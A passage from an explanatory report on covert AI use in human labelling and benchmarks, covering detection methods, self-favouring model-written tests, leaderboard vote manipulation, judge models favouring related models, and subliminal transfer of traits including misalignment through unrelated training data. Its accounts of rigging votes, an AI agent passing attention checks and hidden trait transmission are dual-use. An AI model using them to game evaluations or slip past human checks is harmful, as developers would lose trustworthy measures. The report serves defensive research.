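so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They then replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini and tested whether α stayed within a small margin. For film ratings it did, averaging 0.199 both before and after. For judgments of whether political statements were true, α was 0.098 before and 0.100 after, but the results varied too much to establish that the groups were equivalent.

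Neither result is much help to a developer trying to catch cheats. Failing to prove that two groups are equivalent does not show that the model stands out. Passing is also fairly easy in a large group. The film test replaced one rater in 19, and even random ratings lowered α only from 0.199 to 0.164.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) used a more sensitive design with newer models. They drew three human labels for each item, replaced one with a model's label, and tested whether disagreement rose by more than 10%. With a standard prompt, models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. On a persuasion dataset, every model failed, and agreement dropped from 0.31 to 0.18 or less.

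On MultiPref, a dataset of human choices between chatbot answers, agreement among people was 0.28. It rose to 0.33 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one of the three raters, so Gemini agreed with the other two more than a typical person did. A company that monitors raters by their agreement with colleagues would probably consider someone who copies from Gemini better than average. It could not treat unusually high agreement as suspicious either, because its best raters also show it.

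### Peer prediction

A choice copied from a chatbot may look like a human's own, so Zhang and colleagues look for information that the chatbot doesn't have. If two people independently agree on answers that a chatbot rejects, and do so more often than chance would produce, they have probably both noticed something real. A worker who only copies the chatbot can't contribute to such agreement.

The idea builds on peer prediction, a set of methods from economics for rewarding honest answers when nobody knows the right ones. The simplest version pays workers for agreeing with each other, but a lazy worker can exploit it. If only 5% of comments in a dataset are toxic, someone who always answers "not toxic" will agree with an accurate colleague 95% of the time.

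A 2016 version, called correlated agreement, removes this advantage with a penalty. The score is how often two workers agree on the same question, minus how often one worker's answer to that question matches the other's answer to a different one. Someone who always says "not toxic" agrees 95% of the time in both comparisons and scores zero. An attentive worker agrees more often on the same question than on different ones, and so gets a positive score.

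This version fails against annotators who copy a chatbot, because their answers change with the question, as an attentive annotator's would. Two people who copy the same chatbot also agree almost perfectly.

### Removing what the chatbot already knows

Zhang and colleagues fix this by having the buyer label the same questions with a chatbot. They sort the questions by the chatbot's answer and calculate the agreement score separately within each group:

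score = Σₖ P(k) × [ A_same(k) − A_different(k) ]

P(k) is the share of questions to which the buyer's chatbot gave answer k. Among those questions, A_same(k) is how often the worker and a colleague agree on the same question, and A_different(k) is how often the worker's answer to one question agrees with the colleague's answer to another. On scales with more than two levels, two answers count as agreeing if they occur together more often than by chance.

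The following example shows why a worker who copies the chatbot scores zero. Each comparison has two answers, A and B. Overall, people and the chatbot each choose A half the time. Most people prefer A in 70% of the comparisons where the chatbot chooses A, and B in 70% of those where it chooses B. A careful worker agrees with the majority 90% of the time.

Among comparisons where the chatbot chose A, a careful worker also chooses A 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). Two careful workers agree 82% of the time on the same comparison (0.9² + 0.1²) and 55% of the time on different comparisons (0.66² + 0.34²), so their score is the difference, 0.27. A copier answers A to every comparison in this group. A careful worker matches that answer 66% of the time whether the two labels come from the same comparison or different ones, so the copier's score is zero.

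| Pair of workers | Score without the chatbot's labels | Score with the chatbot's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two careful workers | 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 | 0.82 − 0.55 = 0.27 |
| A copier and a careful worker | 0.66 − 0.50 = 0.16 | 0.66 − 0.66 = 0 |
| Two copiers | 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 |

Without the chatbot's labels, two copiers get the best score of all. With them, two copiers get nothing.

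In practice, a copier's score is not exactly zero, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days. Suppose one comparison in five is a close call that the chatbot answers at random, and it answers each of the others the same way every time. Within a group, two copiers then agree 90% of the time on the same comparison and 82% of the time on different ones, so their score is 0.08.

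### What the method assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first covers what they call naive strategies, in which a worker reports an honest opinion on some questions and guesses or copies on the rest, without considering what their honest opinion would be. Compared with these strategies, honesty earns the best score as long as, after allowing for the buyer's labels, two people's answers are more closely related than a copied answer is to a person's or to another copied answer. The proofs also assume that questions are similar to one another and, in practice, that workers are too, because the buyer rarely has enough data to model each worker separately.

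The second guarantee covers every strategy, including mixtures of the worker's opinion and the chatbot's. It requires the buyer's labels to account for almost everything that copied answers have in common, both with each other and with the true answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this requirement on real data with five language models, and it did not hold. Even two fresh sets of answers from the same model stayed correlated after the researchers controlled for a third set.

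The weaker condition held in nearly every case. The exception was preference data when GPT-4 produced the labels of both the copiers and the buyer. The remaining correlation between two copiers was then 0.256, compared with 0.225 between two people, so two GPT-4 copiers would still outscore two honest workers. A few copiers among many honest workers would score badly because most of their colleagues would be human, but if nearly half the crowd copied, the copiers could outscore the honest workers.

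### Results with simulated copiers

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two collections. One contains 3,459 social media comments, each labelled by five workers as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons with four labels each. Nobody knew which workers had cheated, so the researchers treated all the original labels as honest and replaced some workers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied a chatbot on every item, some guessed, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. Each kind made up between 0% and 20% of the workers.

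The table shows the chance that each method scores a random honest worker above a random cheat on the preference data. Random guessing would give 0.5. The middle column shows results for the EM algorithm, a classic method that estimates each worker's error rate from their disagreements with the other workers.

| Chatbot that copiers used | Correlated agreement | EM algorithm | With the chatbot's labels |
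|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The older EM algorithm matches or beats the new method against copiers who use weak models, because those models' unusual choices make the copiers look like bad workers. The new method is clearly better only against GPT-4, the strongest of the five models and the most relevant today. It is also more dependable there, scoring about 0.77 in the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, while the two older methods fell to about 0.4, which means they ranked cheats above honest workers.

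A score of 0.85, reached with an average of about 180 labels per worker, is still too low to justify dismissing people. If the individual scores of cheats and honest workers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest workers would catch only about 20% of the cheats. The true figure may be somewhat better, because some of the original workers may have been cheats whom the test counted as honest.

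Buyers need to label only some of the items with a chatbot. In nearly all the tests, labelling half was enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement, and a fifth was sometimes enough. Even labelling all 10,461 comparisons would be cheap, at less than a cent each, or about $100 at most.

It is harder to guess which chatbot a worker copied from. If the buyer's labels come from a different model, the copied labels keep more of their correlation with human ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a worker's score once for each likely model and keeping the lowest, since a copier should score badly for at least one model and an honest worker should score well for all of them. This worked best when the simulated copiers chose between two models and the buyer had labels from both. Workers who all use different chatbots are less of a problem, because their labels agree less and older methods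 can detect them.

A more basic limit is that the method becomes less able to distinguish honest workers from copiers as chatbots improve. Suppose the chatbot in the example above always chose the answer that most people prefer. Careful workers would still make independent mistakes 10% of the time, but within each group they would agree 82% of the time, whether they judged the same comparison or different ones. They would therefore score zero, just like copiers. Gemini's results on MultiPref suggest that this is becoming a practical concern, at least for ordinary comparisons.

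### Copying only when unsure

The first guarantee does not always hold for workers who use a chatbot selectively. Zhang and colleagues' proof includes a case in which two workers earn more than honest ones by giving one of the answers only when it matches both their own opinion and the chatbot's answer. That case violates the researchers' assumption that a worker's opinion and a copied answer are related only through the true answer. But selective copying can also earn workers more in a simpler way, which the model omits because it represents workers' opinions but not how sure they are.

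Suppose half of the comparisons where the chatbot chose A are easy and half are hard. All attentive workers give the same answer on each easy comparison, and that answer is A in 70% of them. On the hard ones, honest workers have to guess. Some workers judge the easy ones themselves and copy the chatbot on the hard ones.

| Pair of workers | Agreement on the same comparison | Agreement on different comparisons | Score |
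|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 75% | 52% | 0.23 |
| A selective copier and an honest worker | 75% | 57% | 0.18 |
| Two selective copiers | 100% | 74.5% | 0.255 |

A selective copier takes half of their labels from the chatbot, yet scores 0.18 when paired with an honest colleague, not far below the 0.23 an honest worker would score. Copying a random half would lower the score to about 0.12. If selective copying is common, selective copiers score higher than honest workers. Planted comparisons with an obvious right answer wouldn't catch them either, because they answer easy comparisons themselves.

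Zhang and colleagues call such mixed strategies "complex and impractical", but many people would naturally ask a chatbot for help with the hard cases. A worker can also mix their own opinion with the chatbot's without meaning to. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment where 410 annotators produced more than 7,000 labels, some of them after seeing a language model's suggestion. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they moved the labels strongly towards the model's. Someone who looks at a chatbot's choice "just to check" may therefore submit a blend that neither guarantee covers in practice.

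Selective copying also weakens J-Detector, since the worker's own choices dilute the pattern it detects. A chatbot could also try to imitate the worker. In *PersonaJudge*, the recommended setup showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight of an annotator's past choices with spoken explanations. The model then correctly predicted that person's choice among three options 56–58% of the time, compared with 48–50% without the examples. The gain is modest and the model is old, so imitation is probably a smaller problem for now than workers simply asking a good chatbot to choose.

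### What a developer needs for each method

| Requirement | J-Detector | Peer prediction with chatbot labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels known to be human | Yes, for training | No |
| Labels from the chatbot that workers use | Yes, for training | Yes, for a good share of the items |
| Several raters per item | No | Yes |
| Many labels per worker | At least 16, preferably 60 or more | 73 to 180 on average in the tests |
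| Text of the answers | Yes, to measure their features | Yes, so that the buyer's chatbot can label them |

The main difficulty for J-Detector is getting labels that are known to be human. Its human examples came from HelpSteer3, whose labels NVIDIA collected after ChatGPT's release. NVIDIA banned raters from using language models, but nobody outside can check how well the ban worked. If some raters copied their choices from a language model, J-Detector learned to treat copied choices as human. A developer could pay supervised raters to produce labels without AI help, but would need new sets as its tasks and the chatbots change.

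Peer prediction avoids this problem but needs several people to label the same items. It would suit NVIDIA's process well, since three to five people score each comparison. A project with one rater per item would have to pay for more labels. At a dollar per comparison, having someone else repeat 100 of a suspect's comparisons would cost at least $100. That is reasonable for investigating one contractor but expensive for thousands of them.

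When raters also write text, both approaches can use it. Li and colleagues combined J-Detector with a text classifier to find AI-written peer reviews. With only 60 training examples, the combination scored 74.6%, against 67.2% for the text classifier alone. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 reduce each review to 19 numbers recording whether it praised, criticised or ignored qualities such as novelty and clarity. They then removed whatever matched a chatbot's review and compared what was left. This method measures opinions rather than wording, so in principle it could catch a chatbot's judgment rewritten in a worker's own words without flagging honest reviewers who only had their prose polished. The researchers describe it as a first attempt with much room for improvement.

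Both methods are more useful for cleaning data than for punishing people. Take the usual 10,000 items, 30% of them AI-made, and suppose that each worker copied either all of their labels from one known chatbot or none. With 85% recall and a 15% false-positive rate, roughly what J-Detector's result for 16 choices implies, filtering would remove 2,550 copied labels and 1,050 honest ones. The AI-made share would fall to 7%. Losing 15% of the honest labels may be acceptable if the developer pays the workers anyway. But the honest labels lost would not be a random sample. J-Detector would tend to remove people whose tastes resemble a model's, and peer prediction those whose tastes differ from everyone else's.

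## AI-written answers in benchmarks and crowdsourced evaluations

Undisclosed AI use can distort the tests developers use to check a model, as well as the data they use to train it. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers had noticed AI use. The most common purpose, reported by 58 of the 100, was to evaluate models' outputs, while 38 had collected answers to train models.

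### What researchers did with the answers

The survey ran online from August 2025 to March 2026. The team recruited respondents through social media, mailing lists, personal contacts and emails to people who had recently published on crowdsourcing in language technology. The 44% figure could be too high, because researchers who had met the problem were probably more willing to respond, or too low, because others may have received AI-written answers without noticing. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of this survey, which had no instruction against doing so.

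Forty-one of the 44 researchers had expected AI use before they collected their data, and 31 of those took precautions. Twenty-one warned workers, 19 included attention checks, 10 disabled copy and paste, and 6 added CAPTCHAs. Of the ten who did nothing, five were unsure what to do. These figures can't show which precautions work, because they cover only researchers who saw AI-written answers anyway. But the two most common precautions, warnings and attention checks, look weak. In the EPFL experiment of 2023, directly asking workers not to use AI reduced its use only modestly, and Westwood's AI agent passed nearly every attention check.

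Most of the 44 researchers who found AI-written answers said they excluded or labelled them. A quarter set some aside for separate analysis, and six (13.6%) kept some without special treatment. Keeping the answers unlabelled is the worst choice for an evaluation, because nobody can later recalculate the result without them. Anyone who failed to notice AI-written answers also kept them unlabelled.

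Velutharambath and colleagues recommend comparing results before and after filtering out suspicious records. Suppose raters prefer a new model to an old one in 56% of comparisons. If the figure is still 55% without those records, the conclusion doesn't depend on them. If it drops to 50%, the new model's whole advantage came from records that a chatbot may have produced.

Respondents disagreed about when AI help is acceptable. Of the 120 who answered that question, 14 said it never is, 61 described cases where some help would be fine, such as correcting grammar, and 40 accepted unrestricted use in studies about AI use. The team concludes that crowdsourcing can survive only if researchers stop treating it as a quick way to collect or validate data. That seems right for evaluations, which many teams crowdsource because it is quick.

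### How Humanity's Last Exam vetted its questions

Benchmark questions usually come from experts, who have more to lose than crowdworkers if someone catches them cheating. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, is a good test of how much benchmark makers check submissions. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, and Scale AI collected the questions in 2024. CAIS's call for contributions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the resulting paper.

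The call required questions to be "your own work" but set no rule on using AI to write them. A mathematician who had a chatbot draft a problem and then corrected it could honestly believe that the result met this requirement. The organisers also kept some questions private to catch models that had memorised the public ones. Private questions, like the marker strings in some benchmarks, can show whether a benchmark leaked into training data, but not who wrote it.

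For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contributors had to give their name and affiliation and supply a worked solution with each question. The organisers tested each question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Reviewers with graduate training then commented on the remaining questions, and organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. None of these steps tested whether a person wrote the question.

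The difficulty test keeps out some AI-written material, because a model can often answer the questions it writes. But it also favours questions with wrong reference answers, since a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail. Suppose 5% of submissions have a wrong reference answer and models solve 90% of the others. Out of 1,000 submissions, 95 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones would pass, so about a third of the questions that reach human reviewers would be faulty. A contributor who copied a plausible but wrong solution from a chatbot could pass the automatic test more easily than one who wrote a sound question.

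Many errors also got past the reviewers. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the reference answers 15.4% of the time, and about 18% of the time in a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a later effort to correct the benchmark, sorts the defects into errors in the question, the solution and the answer. Its categories include unjustified certainty and reasoning that looks correct but contains subtle mistakes. Chatbots are known for both, but people make these errors too, and no category records whether a person or a chatbot wrote the item.

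An AI-written question with a sound solution should pass every check of accuracy, so checking answers more carefully would not fill this gap. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of a company that tests models, now lists the original HLE among its legacy evaluations and uses a refined version, HLE-Diamond, in its main index. Better answers make the scores more meaningful, but they don't show how many of the questions were first drafted by a chatbot.

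Contributors had easy access to chatbots. In the Substack post *Humanity's last exam*, cesaregardito describes testing questions on five models in the same browser tab while writing them. None of the questions on Galois theory, a branch of algebra, was hard enough to pass, and in three cases a model found a better answer. This was ordinary use of the submission system, but it shows how a model can influence both the choice of questions and the reference answers even when an expert does the writing.

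An organiser who wanted to check authorship would find an expert-written question much easier to investigate than a vote, because it comes with a solution that may run to several paragraphs and a named author who has an employer and perhaps some drafts. A detector alone would be a poor choice, given how many AI-written proofs Pangram missed. The organiser would get better evidence by asking the author to explain over a video call where the idea came from and what happens if one assumption changes. A benchmark maker paying $500 or $5,000 a question can afford half an hour of someone's time for at least the prize-winning items.

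### Tests that favour the model that wrote them

If a chatbot secretly wrote part of a benchmark, the main worry is that it would score too well on its own questions. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of several languages, and all three models then translated them. An independent program scored the translations in one version of the experiment, and the model that had written the texts scored them in another.

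The researchers converted the scores into ranks, where 1 is best, and defined a model's bias as

bias = (its average rank on its own test) − (its average rank on the other models' tests).

A negative number means that the model did better on its own test. For example, GPT-4.1 had an average rank of 1.222 on the test it both wrote and judged, 1.525 on Gemini's test and 1.506 on Claude's. The average of the last two is 1.516, so the bias is 1.222 − 1.516, or −0.294.

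| Task | Who judged | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English from four less common languages | Independent program | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Translation into English from four less common languages | The model that wrote the test | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Chat prompts in English | The model that wrote the test | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
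| Chat prompts in Korean | The model that wrote the test | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Chat prompts in Bemba | The model that wrote the test | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

Each model ranked itself first when it both wrote and judged the translation test, which could mislead anyone choosing between them. Writing the test accounted for most of GPT-4.1's bias towards itself, but less than half of Gemini's and Claude's. Xu and colleagues describe the bias on English and Korean chat prompts as near zero. That is fair for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 favoured itself by about the same amount in all three languages.

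The likely cause is repetitive writing. In Bemba, spoken mainly in Zambia, and Aymara, spoken in the Andes, each model relied on a narrow set of phrases that it could translate more easily than other models. The models' English texts were more varied. Choosing the 50 most varied texts out of 200, instead of the 50 least varied, reduced the bias from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and eliminated it for Claude. Covert AI use is therefore a bigger threat to benchmarks in languages with little written material, where developers also have the most trouble finding people to write questions.

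These effects are relative, since the researchers treated the other models' tests as fair. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared tests written by seven models with human-made benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding. To compare tests of different difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. A model's relative score was on average 0.103 higher on its own test than on the human-made benchmark in mathematics, and 0.058 higher in language understanding. For a typical model on a mathematics test where the average score is 60%, the advantage is about six percentage points.

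Covert AI use would probably have a smaller effect. If workers used one chatbot to write 30% of a mathematics test, that chatbot's advantage might be around two points instead of six. If they used several chatbots, the advantages would partly cancel out. A two-point advantage could still reorder closely matched models, but it would not make a weak model look strong.

### Reference answers and human baselines

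Most of the bias that Yuan and colleagues found came from the reference answers. They had models change one part of a benchmark at a time and measured how much each change helped the model that made it. In mathematics, a model's relative score rose by 0.021 when it reworded the questions, by 0.025 when it wrote new ones, and by 0.092 when it supplied the reference answers to human-written questions. In language understanding, the three effects were 0.006, 0.008 and 0.055.

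A model scores higher on a benchmark when it wrote the reference answers, because it tends to repeat its own mistakes. Suppose 20% of its reference answers are wrong. If it later gives the same correct answers and repeats half of its mistakes, it scores 90%. An equally accurate rival that makes mistakes on unrelated questions matches only 80% of the correct reference answers, so it scores 64%. Real models share many mistakes, so the gap is usually much smaller. A benchmark maker with limited money should still pay independent experts to check the answers before worrying about who worded the questions.

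Some benchmarks also report a human baseline, the score that people achieve on the same task. If some of those people copy from a chatbot, the baseline moves towards the chatbot's score. When a share c of the human answers comes from the model under test, and people copy without regard to difficulty, the measured gap between the model and people is

measured gap = (1 − c) × true gap.

The summaries that EPFL collected in 2023 show how AI-written answers could distort a human baseline. Summaries that the classifier labelled as human-written kept 31.2% of the key terms, compared with 40.1% for those it labelled as AI-written. If a third of the summaries in a set were AI-written and a researcher unknowingly used them all as the baseline, human performance would appear to be about 34.2%. A model that kept 33% of the terms would then seem to do worse than people, although it did better than those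 who wrote their own summaries. On tasks where people outperform chatbots, copied answers could instead lower the baseline and hide part of the human advantage.

Researchers sometimes openly use AI in place of human annotators. Yuan and colleagues needed human annotators to separate the effect of new questions from that of wrong answers, but they considered manual annotation impractical for so many experiments and used OpenAI's o3-mini instead. Their paper discloses this, so readers can take it into account. If o3-mini shares mistakes with the models under test, the measured effect of new questions may be wrong, though probably not by enough to change the finding that wrong answers have a much larger effect.

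### Votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank models by votes instead of reference answers. On LMArena, now called Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, companies use the rankings in their marketing, so they have a financial interest in the outcome.

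Arena hides the models' names to stop people from voting for a favourite, but software can often recognise a model from its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes identifying models with simple classifiers based on word frequencies, or by asking the models about their identity. The researchers told the Arena team about this in August 2024 and were given a simulation platform to measure the risk. According to the paper's conference version, an attacker could use about a thousand votes to promote one model or demote its competitors if the site had no bot protection or other defences. This is good evidence that automated votes could change a ranking, but the researchers tested an offline copy, so the result doesn't show that anyone has manipulated the live site.

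Even fewer votes can matter when two models are nearly tied. The Decoder reports that researchers at MIT and IBM Research changed which model came first by removing two of 57,477 ratings. They searched for the most influential ratings, so removing two at random would rarely have the same effect. The result is a reason to treat such models as tied, but it doesn't prove that two dishonest voters could choose the winner.

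A ranking could also shift without any attack if enough visitors asked a chatbot which answer was better. Suppose people prefer model A to model B 51% of the time, while a popular chatbot chooses B 70% of the time because B's answers are longer. If visitors copy the chatbot's choice in 10% of votes, A's share falls to 48.9%, and B moves ahead. Visitors are not paid by the vote, so they have less reason than contractors to save time this way.

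Copied votes are harder to detect than copied preference labels from a contractor. J-Detector needs at least 16 choices from one person, but many visitors may cast only a few votes. Peer prediction needs several people to judge the same pair of answers, but visitors bring their own prompts, so most pairs get a single vote. A site can look for signs of automation, such as many votes from related internet addresses, but these would not reveal someone consulting a chatbot in another window.

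### Benchmarks that use AI openly

Benchmark makers have good reason to let models write the tests, as long as they disclose it. Models now master new tests within months, while human-written replacements are slow and expensive to produce. Yuan and colleagues add that companies need tests for many specialised uses, and that people may eventually be unable to write questions hard enough for the best models. Self-favouring also matters less when the models under test are much weaker than the one that wrote the questions. Xu and colleagues found that Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude ranked three open-weight models in the same order and mostly with little bias, although GPT-4.1 ranked one of them, Qwen3-32B, lower on average than Gemini and Claude did.

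Using several models to write a test can reduce the bias further. In the *Silencer* method, models share lists of topics, reword one another's questions and reconsider their answers after seeing the other models' answers. The method then gives more weight to questions from models whose tests produce results close to the combined ranking. These steps brought self-bias close to zero and raised the correlation with human-made benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. The method can't remove a mistake that all the models share, so people still need to check a sample of the answers.

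For crowdsourced data, Velutharambath and colleagues suggest recording which AI tool a worker used, what kind of help it gave and how much the worker relied on it. A benchmark needs this information for each item, with separate entries for the question, the reference answer and any rewording. The record should also name the exact model version and the person who checked the answer, and state whether that person solved the problem independently or only read the model's solution.

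With such a record, anyone could recalculate a model's score without the questions or answers the model had supplied. If the model's lead over a rival then disappeared, the benchmark would be a poor basis for choosing between them. Contributors would also have less reason to hide AI help if the organisers accepted it, though a prize reserved for human-written questions would still tempt some to lie.

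## What unnoticed AI data does to training and to human checks

When a developer records a model's judgment as a person's, it loses both the human judgment it paid for and the record of where the replacement came from. Developers now deliberately train on large amounts of AI-generated data, often with good results, so it matters which loss causes more harm. Honest labelling would fix the problem if most of the harm comes from the false record, but if most of it comes from the missing human judgment, labelling would only show how much is missing.

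### Inflated agreement with people

Copied labels do their most predictable damage when a developer checks a judge model. Before letting such a model score answers in place of people, the developer usually compares its choices with human labels for the same answers. Suppose the judge agrees with people's own choices at a rate A, and with choices copied from a chatbot at a rate B. If workers copied a share q of the supposedly human labels, then

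observed agreement = (1 − q)A + qB.

If A is 70% and B is 90% (both invented figures), and q is 35%, about the share EPFL researchers estimated for paid summaries in 2023, the developer observes 0.65 × 70% + 0.35 × 90% = 77%. The seven points above A reflect the judge's resemblance to a chatbot.

The error can also lead the developer to pick the wrong judge. Another judge that agrees with people 74% of the time, and with the copied chatbot equally often, would be the better choice, but the developer would pass over it because its score of 74% would be lower.

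Solving the formula for A gives the correction:

A = (observed agreement − qB) / (1 − q).

With the figures above, this is (77% − 31.5%)/0.65, or 70%. The developer needs both q and B to use it. It can estimate q with the prevalence methods already used on summaries and surveys, and B by having the suspected chatbot label the same items, if it guesses the right chatbot and prompts it much as the workers did. If the developer put q at 25% instead of 35%, it would get 72.7%. If it put B at 80% instead of 90%, it would get 75.4%, and most of the inflation would remain.

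The correction also assumes that workers copy labels for easy and hard items equally often. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and the judge agrees with people on 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, so its true agreement is 70%. If all the copied labels are for hard items, a developer that knows q and B exactly will still get 81%, because the formula recovers agreement only on the items that people judged themselves.

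It may be cheaper to collect new labels. With 1,000 labels, the observed 77% has a margin of sampling error of about 2.6 points, and dividing by 0.65 widens that to 4.0. A developer could get the same precision from 500 labels that people produce under supervision, without estimating q or B.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* measured a case of this inflation. Crowdworkers applied a set of 20 labels to 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five people judged each excerpt, and a label counted if three of them chose it. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The same comparison for Llama 3.1 gave 0.44 and 0.79. The two models also matched each other better (0.62) than either matched unaided people, so copied labels can raise a judge model's score even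 if the workers used another company's chatbot.

### Judge models that favour their relatives

Copied demonstrations can distort a later automated check. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judge models often favour models trained on answers from the judge itself or a closely related model. They gave 30,000 prompts to each of three teacher models and fine-tuned separate copies of a small pretrained model on each teacher's answers. They then had the students of two teachers answer the same questions and asked both teachers which student had done better.

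To calculate the preference leakage score, first average the win rates each student gets from the two teachers. The student's result is how far its own teacher's figure is above that average, as a percentage of the average. For example, if GPT-4o's student wins 62% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 38% when Gemini judges, the average is 50% and the result is 24%. The final score is the mean of the two students' results. Because each result compares two judges' verdicts on the same student, the student's quality largely cancels out.

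| Teachers, who also judged | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias disappeared for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, probably because the two judges have similar tastes. The score depends on differences between the judges, so similar tastes would bring it close to zero. Every large score involves Gemini, and three teachers are too few to tell how common such pairs are.

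Leakage also fell when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series, and to 2.8% when they were older models from the same companies.

The kind of training data also made a large difference. The score was only 5.2% when the students learned from the teachers' choices between answers. They were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A contractor who pastes in chatbot demonstrations therefore probably biases later checks more than one who copies a chatbot's choices between answers.

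Li and colleagues also mixed AI-made demonstrations with human-written ones. Leakage rose with the share of AI-made demonstrations, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared. Filtering that misses some AI-written demonstrations should therefore reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

A judge can favour a related student without recognising it. The judges did about as well as guessing or worse when asked to identify their own students' answers. A small classifier trained to tell three students' answers apart was right 82.4% of the time. Much of the favouritism seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

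Later work supports this explanation. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families judge one another's answers in 9,312 comparisons. On average, a family's answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from other judges. The advantage ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Controlling for human opinions of the answers did not reduce it, although those opinions were noisy. Controlling for how predictable the text was to each judge reduced the estimated effect by 61%. No judge scored its own answers and the researchers trained no student models, so this is evidence about judges' preference for answers from their own family, not about leakage through training data.

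If a developer knows that GPT-4o wrote some of its demonstrations, it can choose an unrelated model as the judge. A developer that believes people wrote them has no reason to avoid using GPT-4o as the judge, and could mistake higher scores caused by the judge's familiarity with the style for an improvement in its own model.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Models can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe the design and repeat part of it in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else,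 then fine-tune a student, which starts as a copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student is often more likely than a control student to name the teacher's favourite. Cloud and colleagues also tested code and written reasoning as the training data, and misalignment as the trait.

The replication confirmed the effect for Qwen2.5-7B, but it was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Some effects were very large. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Other effects were reversed, and students whose teachers favoured dogs, elephants or tigers became less likely to name those animals.

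An AI-text detector would not help against this kind of hidden bias, because identifying data as AI-made would not show which part was harmful. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher model's number sequences from an unbiased one's, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing.

The effect is fragile, however. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the usual method produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One Qwen student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT named wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt. With Qwen's default prompt, it named them in 0.9%, less often than before training.

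Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Their title is too strong, because further experiments with up to a million examples and better-tuned learning rates have produced the effect in full training too.

A shared starting point is not always necessary either. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Through Noise* that traits could pass between small image classifiers with different hidden layers, as long as their output layers were compatible.

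The risk to alignment data depends on which chatbot the workers use. A contractor who pastes text from ChatGPT into a project that trains ChatGPT may come close to the experimental conditions, because the two models could share a base model. Unlike the model in the owl experiment, though, an ordinary chatbot has not been told to love owls. It could pass on its general tendencies, but the new model may already have many of them. None of these experiments used contractors' data, so the size of the risk in practice is unknown.

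### Traits carried by choices alone

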